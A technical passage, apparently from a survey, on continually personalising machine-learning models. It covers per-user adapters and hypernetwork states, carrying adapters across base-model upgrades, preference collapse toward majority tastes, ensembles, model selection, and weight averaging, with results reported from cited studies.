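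The tests used product reviews by 200 people and abstracts by 200 researchers, and the model always had to predict texts that came later than the ones it had seen. Its predictions were scored from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the real text's word sequence the model reproduced.

| Method | Reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen shared model | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Adapter retrained on the user's whole history at each update | 16.2 | 22.5 |
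| WASP | 16.6 | 24.5 |

The gains in quality are small, but retraining an adapter took more than 100 times as much computation per update as WASP once a user's history reached 20,000 tokens. A WASP update took between 62 and 162 milliseconds on powerful graphics processors. The language model and hypernetwork together needed 17.3 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for most phones.

Xie and colleagues also tried updating only when the current adapter performed poorly enough on new texts relative to the shared model, instead of after every batch. One setting of this rule cut the number of updates by about half and left the scores almost unchanged.

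To test whether the state could change without losing preferences that still held, the researchers simulated people who liked or disliked four film genres and later reversed some preferences. WASP gave the right answer for every reversed preference and for 99.7% of those the update didn't mention. Adapters retrained on the whole history scored 51% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, WASP had been trained on 96,000 similar episodes, and real people rarely state their tastes so clearly.

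The personal part can also be text, which users can read and correct. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, store a list of statements about a user's preferences, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. They found that information can be lost from a list much as it is from weights. If a language model rewrites one running list after each batch of conversations, it can replace older observations that are still valid with recent ones, and mistakes carry over into later versions.

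The remedy is to write a separate list for each batch and periodically compare several lists before merging them. In a test of predicting people's flight choices, this raised accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% with one small model but lowered it from 74.8% to 74.0% with another.

### When the shared model changes

The shrinkage example shows why old personal parts stop fitting when the shared model changes. Suppose a user's 36 samples average 3 and the population mean is 0. The estimate is 2.7, so the team stores a correction of +2.7. If retraining then moves the population mean to 1, adding the old correction gives 3.7, whereas recalculating from the user's samples gives 2.8.

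Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Heirloom*, measured this problem for language models on phones. They trained personal adapters to predict which of 15 tags each of 19 people would give a film, then replaced the base model. In one case the new model had the same architecture and the old adapter still loaded, but accuracy fell by 7.2 points and 23% of the previously correct answers changed.

The other three upgrades changed the architecture, so the old adapters no longer fitted. The table shows the change in accuracy points relative to the old personalised model.

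| After the upgrade | Qwen, about 2 billion weights | Qwen, 4 billion weights | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the new model's non-personal adapter | −15.4 | −12.1 | −13.7 |
| Retrain on the user's films and tags | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| Learn from the old model, using the user's films without tags | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Learn from the old model, using public film descriptions | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.9 |

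Retraining works well if the phone has kept the user's labels. If it hasn't, the old personalised model can generate substitute labels. The phone runs that model on a set of film descriptions, saves the probability it gives each tag, and trains a new adapter to match those probabilities. When the researchers used an old model without the personal adapter as the teacher, accuracy fell by 10.6 to 15 points, so the benefit came from what the adapter had learned about the user.

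On a recent phone, the 4-billion-weight upgrade took 38 minutes and used 20% of the battery. The new adapter also tends to reproduce the old one's mistakes, which retraining on real labels would partly correct.

Copying is sometimes less harmful. *ReLoRA* (2026) reports that adapters trained on one version of Llama 3.1 gave different results on later versions, depending on how the model had changed. For image generators, *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter to strengthening or weakening features that the shared model already has. These adapters transferred an artistic style to related models without retraining, but the restriction prevents them from learning new features.

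Because every refresh can require new personal parts, a team shouldn't refresh the shared model for small gains. The curve that Kaifosh and Reardon fitted to their handwriting results gives a sense of scale. For large models, it puts the error rate at about

2.1 + 26.1 N^(−0.36) per cent

where N is the number of training participants in hundreds. Going from 3,200 to 6,400 people lowers the error from 9.6% to 7.9%, but adding only 320 people lowers it to 9.3%. Retraining when the number of users has doubled, which also keeps the computing cost down, therefore seems a reasonable default.

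During a refresh, the team should save a version number with every personal part and keep the old shared model available until each user's new part has passed the release test. Serving two models for a while is expensive, but without the old one, a user who returns after a year would have a personal part that no available model can load.

### A shared model that serves the majority

Shrinkage minimises the average error over all users, but it can increase the error for unusual ones. Suppose a user has supplied four samples and their best value is 3 above the population mean. The formula puts half of the weight on the mean, so the estimate falls 1.5 short on average. The expected squared error for this user is 2.5, compared with 1 if the estimate used only their own data.

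Shared networks can have the same bias. *PrefMoE* (Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer, 2026) describes *preference collapse*, in which a model trained on many users attributes popular tastes to people who don't have them. Its benchmark has 50 users with preferences in entertainment, fashion, lifestyle, shopping and travel. The model receives a picture, such as one of a yoga class, and answers questions about whether a particular user would like what it shows.

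The collapse rate is the share of yes-or-no questions about things a user does not prefer where the model says yes and the thing is more popular than the user's actual preference. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles text and images, the rate was 62.3% without further training and 34.3% after fine-tuning all its weights. In both cases the model received a written description of the user's preferences with each question, so supplying the right information was not enough to prevent collapse.

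PrefMoE represents each user's taste in an area as a shared average plus a personal difference. It stores the difference under the user's ID and uses it to choose among several adapters. With the same underlying model, this lowered the collapse rate to 12.3% and raised accuracy on preference questions from 44.1% to 67.3%.

Giving each user only a learned vector did not prevent collapse, and this basic version had a collapse rate of 60.3%. Adding a separate representation of each user's profile, such as their appearance and description, lowered the rate to 33.3%. Giving more weight to rare preferences during training raised accuracy but barely changed the collapse rate. Adding artificial users with new combinations of tastes reduced it more, as did penalising overlap between a user's differences in separate areas.

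The collapse rate counts only wrong "yes" answers, so a model could improve it by answering "no" more often. Accuracy also rose, which suggests that this is not the main reason the rate improved. But accuracy remained lower for people with rare tastes. It rose from 28% to 53% on preferences shared by at most four users and from 50% to 73% on those shared by nine or more, so the gap narrowed only from 22 points to 20.

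Lyu and colleagues also divided the users into ten groups and changed one group's preferences at a time, training only on the new data. Averaged over the groups, PrefMoE's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 60.7%, while that of a rival, TG-LLaVA, fell from 54.1% to 49.6%. PrefMoE finished 11 points ahead but lost more points than TG-LLaVA (6.9 against 4.6) and a slightly larger share of its initial accuracy.

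The starting scores were measured before any preferences changed, so these drops combine forgetting with failure to learn the new preferences. They still suggest that a system with personal parts can get worse if its shared parts keep training. All users share PrefMoE's adapters and the layers that choose among them, so updating those on one group can change the answers for the rest.

A personal part may also differ little from one user to the next. Xie and colleagues measured how similar each method's adapters were across users. The average cosine similarity was 0.998 for P2P, which works from a written summary of each user, so its adapters were almost identical. The average for WASP was 0.572.

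A team can check for this by swapping one user's history for another's. Xie and colleagues counted how often an adapter built from the user's own history did at least as well as both the shared model and an adapter built from someone else's history. This happened 58% of the time for WASP and 44% for P2P. SHINE, another hypernetwork method, also reached 58%, even though its adapters were more alike than WASP's (0.771), so more distinct adapters are not necessarily more useful.

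The large gains for badly served handwriting users suggest that personal parts can correct a shared model's bias towards the majority. But this only works for people who can provide enough data. Kaifosh and Reardon trained on able-bodied people and say it is unclear whether their generic models will work for patients with motor disabilities. These patients may also find a long calibration session hardest, so adding similar people to the shared training set could help them more than a better personalisation method.

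### The cost of keeping users apart

Personalisation is not worthwhile for every task. If people barely differ, τ² is small and even a lot of personal data should get little weight. Chen and colleagues required personal adapters to improve average accuracy by at least three points and to help more than half of the users before studying how to transfer them. For predicting product ratings, adapters on their smallest model helped no more than half of the users, although each user had supplied hundreds of reviews.

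Storage depends mostly on what the team keeps for each person:

| Personal part | Size per user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 60-million-weight handwriting decoder, at two bytes per weight | 120 MB | 120 TB |
| Adapter for a language model with 1.7 billion weights, from *Heirloom* | 35 MB | 35 TB |
| WASP's user state | 8.7 MB | 8.7 TB |
| A page of text | about 3 KB | 3 GB |

A server that stores the personal parts has to fetch the right one quickly for each request and apply different parts to requests it processes together. Adapters make this possible because all the requests use the same large model, whereas full copies of the model need separate memory for each active user. These problems don't arise when each part stays on its owner's device.

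The system also has to identify the user, since people share tablets, borrow headsets and use products without logging in. In the handwriting test, loading the user's own personal part lowered error by about 8%, and loading someone else's raised it by about 9%. If those figures are typical, loading a personal part is better than using the population model alone only when the chance that it belongs to the user is above about 50%.

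Keeping users apart also means that a new user still encounters a mistake that a thousand others have each corrected. The correction reaches new users only when the team retrains the shared model. Retraining requires either the users' data or a method such as federated learning, in which devices send weight updates instead of raw data. The team must then decide again how much each user should count.

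Keeping the personal part separate makes deletion much easier. If the shared model has never trained on a person's data, deleting their part and any stored history removes everything the system learned from them. Until it is deleted, the personal part needs the same protection as the data it was trained on. Chen and colleagues note that attackers may be able to work out from an adapter whether a particular record was in its training data.

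## Combining several models

A team that fine-tunes a decoder on 27 people in turn produces 27 versions and usually keeps only the last. The older versions worked better for earlier users, so the team could keep some and combine them in an ensemble. *Prediction averaging* runs several models on the same input and averages their answers. *Model selection* picks the stored models that best fit the current user, or counts them more heavily. *Weight averaging* averages the weights of several models to make a single network.

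The methods differ most in cost, shown here for K models of equal size:

| Method | Models to store | Models to run per input | Data needed from the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging predictions | K | K | None |
| Selecting one model | K | 1 | A short recording, sometimes with labels |
| Keeping a running average of weights | 2 | 1 | None |

### Averaging predictions

After each update, the team saves a copy of the model. To classify a new signal, it runs every copy, averages the probabilities for each label and picks the label with the highest average. Later updates never change a saved copy, so no member of the ensemble forgets anything. The drawback is that memory use grows with the number of training sessions, as *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2017) points out.

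For the HGRN muscle decoder, 27 copies take up about 37 megabytes, nearly twice the size of the replay buffer, and each window needs 181 million operations instead of 6.7 million. A phone could handle that. With a large language model, running even a second copy doubles the computation for every reply.

An ensemble can retain what it learned about a user and still misclassify that user's gestures. Suppose user 1 makes a fist in an unusual way. User 1's copy gives "fist" a probability of 0.9 against "open hand", but nine other copies each give it 0.4. The average is 0.45, so the ensemble wrongly predicts "open hand".

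Separate models also miss patterns that a network can learn only by training on everyone's data together. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, split image datasets at random into four chunks and trained a network on one chunk after another. They saved a copy of the network after each chunk, then trained one linear classifier on the combined features of all four copies, using all the data. This ensemble beat naive updating, but a single network trained on all the chunks so far, with the same number of training steps, did better than the ensemble.

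A small experiment with handwritten digits suggests why. The first task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and the second was to tell small digits from large ones in noisy images. The test combined the two by asking for odd or even in noisy images, and joint training did better at this than the ensemble. By analogy, one copy of a decoder might learn from its wearer's data to cope with poor electrode contact, and another copy might learn a rare gesture from a different wearer, but neither would learn to recognise that gesture when contact is poor.

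Replaying about 15% of each earlier chunk matched the ensemble, and replaying 30% closed half of the remaining gap to joint training. A penalty on changes to the network's outputs also roughly matched the ensemble and required storing only one previous model. The researchers expect the effect to matter less when a team only lightly fine-tunes a large pretrained model. Their chunks were random samples of images, so the percentages may not carry over to users.

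An ensemble may work better with a few capable members than with many small ones. *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (2026) compares ways of dividing 16 fixed, random feature extractors among image classifiers. Four classifiers with four extractors each did better than both 16 classifiers with one each and a single classifier with all 16.

### Choosing models that fit the person

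A returning user with an account can load their own saved copy of the model, which counts as a personal part. Selecting among saved models is for users who are new or whom the system can't identify. The team stores a summary of each earlier user's signal with that user's model, compares the current user's signal with these summaries, and uses the models of the most similar users.

Using just one other person's model is risky, because it usually works worse than the population model, as Kaifosh and Reardon found with handwriting. Most methods therefore combine several models. *cAPM* (2026), a system for pace-mapping (a procedure for finding the source of an abnormal heart rhythm), does this when it cannot keep past data. A small extra network takes the input x and outputs a weight for each stored model, and the prediction is

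G(x) = Σ wⱼ(x) fⱼ(x)

where fⱼ(x) is model j's prediction and wⱼ(x) its weight. The extra network learns these weights from the current task, and at first it randomly drops some of its connections. It drops fewer with each round of data, so it can rely more on the best model as evidence accumulates. PrefMoE's choice among shared adapters is a related design.

When a new person provides no labels, similarity has to come from the signal alone. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Brain foundation model-guided source-selective domain adaptation for cross-subject EEG decoding*, choose whose *data* to train on, but the same rule could choose whose model to use. They pass everyone's EEG through a large pretrained network and measure the distance dₛ between the new person's features and those of each earlier person s. The weight for person s is

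wₛ = exp(−dₛ/τ) / Σ exp(−dⱼ/τ)

where τ is the median distance and the sum runs over all earlier people. They keep everyone whose weight is above average.

This rule cannot detect that a new person is unlike all the earlier ones. If the distances to three earlier people are 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the rule keeps the first person. If the distances are 10, 20 and 30, τ is also ten times as large, so the weights are the same and the rule still keeps the first person, although nobody is a good match. A team should add an absolute limit on distance and fall back on the population model beyond it. Poor matches can do harm, and the survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) describes avoiding "negative transfer" from dissimilar people as the purpose of such weighting.

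SPICED, the EEG method that averages the saved models of 15 earlier people, has an absolute similarity threshold. If no earlier person is similar enough to the newcomer, Zhou and colleagues average the three closest models and adapt the result to the newcomer without replay. If some people pass the threshold, each one's weight is 0.2 times their similarity to the newcomer plus 0.8 times the average strength of their links. A person with similarity 0.9 and link strength 0.2 would therefore get a weight of 0.34, while a person with similarity 0.3 and link strength 2 would get 1.66, almost five times as much despite being a poorer match. Links to people with unusual signals also tend to weaken over time, so a newcomer who resembles one of them may get little benefit from that person's model.

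Labels let the team select a model more directly, but a short test can mislead. If 27 stored models are all 70% accurate for a new person and the team tests them on 50 labelled windows, the best will probably score about 83% by luck. The team should compare the chosen model with the population model on fresh data before using it.

### Averaging weights

In the earlier example of two users whose losses are lowest at 0 and 1, averaging their models gives 0.5. This cuts each user's worst loss from 0.5 to 0.125. A penalty with λ = 1 also gives 0.5, but averaging needs no further training.

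Real networks multiply weights together, so averaging two models' weights can produce a useless model. For example, a network that computes abx from an input x outputs x both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging those weights gives a = b = 0, and the network then outputs zero for every input. Averaging the two models' predictions would still give x.

The two settings of the weights lie in separate regions of low loss, with a ridge of high loss between them. Large networks have a huge number of equivalent settings, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights often stay in one region, where averaging the weights works. A team can check this by measuring the loss at the midpoint and a few other points between the models.

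The same problem can affect low-rank adapters, since each adapter is a product of two matrices. Averaging A₁ with A₂ and B₁ with B₂ introduces mixed terms such as A₁B₂, which neither user's training produced. It is safer to average the products A₁B₁ and A₂B₂ and add the result to the frozen weights.

Even within one region, averaging can erase knowledge that doesn't conflict with any other user's. Suppose one of ten users needs a certain weight to be 1, and the other nine users' data doesn't affect it, so it stays at 0 in their models. Averaging the ten models sets the weight to 0.1, which reduces the first user's loss only from 0.5 to 0.405. Joint training would have set the weight to 1 without raising anyone else's loss.

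Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, found this kind of dilution in image classifiers. They fine-tuned two copies of a pretrained network, one on pictures with a small coloured patch in one corner and the other on pictures with a patch of grey noise in another corner. Each patch gave away the answer, and each model was over 98.5% accurate when its own patch was present. When they blended the two models, the blend was much worse at using either patch, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures held steady or improved. When both models had learned the same patch, the blend kept most of the ability to use it.

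Averaging therefore tends to keep what most users share and lose what is specific to one user. The damage was smaller when the second model was trained starting from the first than when both were trained separately from the pretrained network, so successive checkpoints are better candidates for averaging than models trained in parallel.

In *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024) tested this on a longer sequence. They trained an image-and-text model on 41 datasets over 20 stages, with a fixed amount of training at each stage. The score combines accuracy on those datasets with accuracy on 22 others that the model never trained on.

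| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Train each model from the original weights, then merge them all | 54.6% |
| The same, with replay during training | 58.2% |
| The same, with replay and more weight on recent models | 58.9% |
| One model, fine-tuned in sequence with replay | 59.1% |

A single model with replay therefore did at least as well as merging separately trained models, and it didn't require storing old checkpoints. The merging formula made little difference. Other evidence is mixed. The survey *Lifelong Representations* (2026) cites one study in which merging gained little compared with replay and another in which merging with replay gave the best results.

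Merging takes less computation than full retraining. *MeMo* (2026), which trains a language model to store the content of documents, reports that merging cut computation by a third when documents arrived in two batches, and estimates a 5.5-fold reduction for ten. Accuracy was measurably lower. Naive updating would save as much computation, because it also processes each batch only once.

### Fast and slow learners

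A team can also average weights continuously. It trains a *working copy* on recent data and keeps an exponential moving average of that copy's weights. At each update, the average keeps a share d (the *decay rate*) of its old value and takes the rest from the working copy, so it changes more slowly than the working copy does. Hinton and Plaut used a similar idea in 1987 when they built a network with fast and slow weights, as Kemker and colleagues recount.

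With a decay rate of d, the average covers about the last 1/(1 − d) updates. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, give a usual range of 0.9 to 0.9999, or 10 to 10,000 updates. At 100 training steps per user, with the average updated at every step, d = 0.998 covers about five users and d = 0.9999 about a hundred. If the team updates the average only every 16 steps, the same d covers 16 times as many users.

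A long memory also preserves the starting weights. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) warns that these weights keep a considerable share of the average unless the memory is much shorter than the training run. After 27 users at d = 0.9999, they would still make up 76% of the average. This is acceptable if they come from a good population model, but not if they are random.

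The slow copy can be much less weighted toward recent users than the working copy. Suppose the team fine-tunes the working copy for 100 steps per user and updates the average once after each user, with d = 0.9. In the one-weight model, the newest of 27 users has 6% of the slow copy's weight, compared with 63% of the working copy's. The first user has 0.7% instead of almost nothing. Because the slow copy barely adapts to the newest person, a product could use the working copy for that person and the slow copy for everyone else.

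Averaging needs only one extra copy of the model and very little computation. But Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that averages over a long stretch of training could fail completely in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales features using their stored means and spreads. Recomputing those statistics for the averaged network restored its accuracy. With many users, the team should recompute them on data from a balanced mix of people, or separately for each person.

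*Generalize for Future* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2024) applies fast and slow learners to predicting which adverts and products people click on. The system has a working copy, a moving average of the working copy's weights, and a third copy that it replaces at the end of each period. Confusingly, they call the moving average the "fast learner" and the third copy the "slow learner".

For each pair of a clicked and an unclicked item, training pushes the working copy to separate their scores by more than the other two copies do. The loss has the same form as in DPO, with the older copies as the reference. The system makes its predictions with the moving average. The researchers went through each dataset once in time order and tested on the final day. The test scores are the chance that the model ranks a random clicked item above a random unclicked one (for CIKM 2019, a shopping dataset,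 purchases replace clicks).

| Dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Best competing method | Fast and slow learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avazu | 0.744 | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Taobao | 0.621 | 0.624 | 0.632 |
| CIKM 2019 | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.763 |

Training took 2.1 times as long as plain fine-tuning, but predictions took no longer. Most of the gain probably came from the ranking loss rather than averaging. On Taobao, the moving average reached 0.632 with the ranking loss and 0.624 with a loss that only kept the working copy's outputs close to the average's. The text describes the effect of the decay rate backwards, so anyone reimplementing the system should follow the formula for the average instead. The test covers only the final day, so it cannot show whether the model still worked for people who had last visited in the first week.

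Udandarao and colleagues give better evidence about long sequences. The best of the eight combinations they tried was to start each stage from the moving average and deploy that average too. This method kept improving over 50 and 100 stages, while others declined sharply near the end. However, Morales-Brotons and colleagues found no benefit in restarting the working copy from the average within a single training run. Restarting may therefore help mainly when the data changes between stages, as it does when a new user arrives.

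### Combined adapters on real users

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare an ensemble with a single model on a sequence of real users, with the same memory and compute for both. SPICED comes fairly close because it adapts to about a hundred real people per dataset, but it stores a model for each person, while the methods it is compared with do not. It also changes which data is replayed, so its gains may not come from averaging models.

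*Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on adapters, using real Amazon reviews of musical instruments. It trains a language model to recommend products, then updates the model on four further blocks of data. One version fine-tunes a single adapter throughout, while the others freeze old adapters and add them to a new one. The paper tests these versions with a different group of users in each block, and with the reviews in their natural order, so that the same people could reappear. The table shows the change in ranking quality compared with the single adapter.

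| Adapters in use | Different users in each block | Natural order |
|---|---|---|
| All old ones, plus a new one trained from scratch | −8.1% | −26.8% |
| All old ones, plus a new one that starts from the latest | −3.3% | +1.6% |
| Only the latest old one, plus a new one that starts from it | 0.0% | +2.4% |

The gains are tiny in absolute terms (2.4% is about 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1) and could easily be chance. The large losses are harder to explain by chance. The researchers attribute them to frozen adapters mixing current preferences with outdated ones, so that the new adapter has to work around both.

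A team could remove stale members from the ensemble, and some older ensemble methods do so automatically. But a member that does badly on recent data may best serve users who have been away. Yoo and colleagues separately scored users who had been active early, disappeared and come back, as well as users who appeared only in the last block.

| Method | Returning users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Single adapter, plain fine-tuning | 0.0154 | 0.0116 |
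| Latest old adapter plus a new one | 0.0164 | 0.0101 |
| Single adapter with a penalty on change | 0.0170 | 0.0122 |

Combining adapters helped returning users but hurt new ones. A penalty that keeps the adapter close to its state before the update helped both groups and required deploying only one adapter. The result covers one product category, but it suggests trying a single penalised adapter before building an ensemble.
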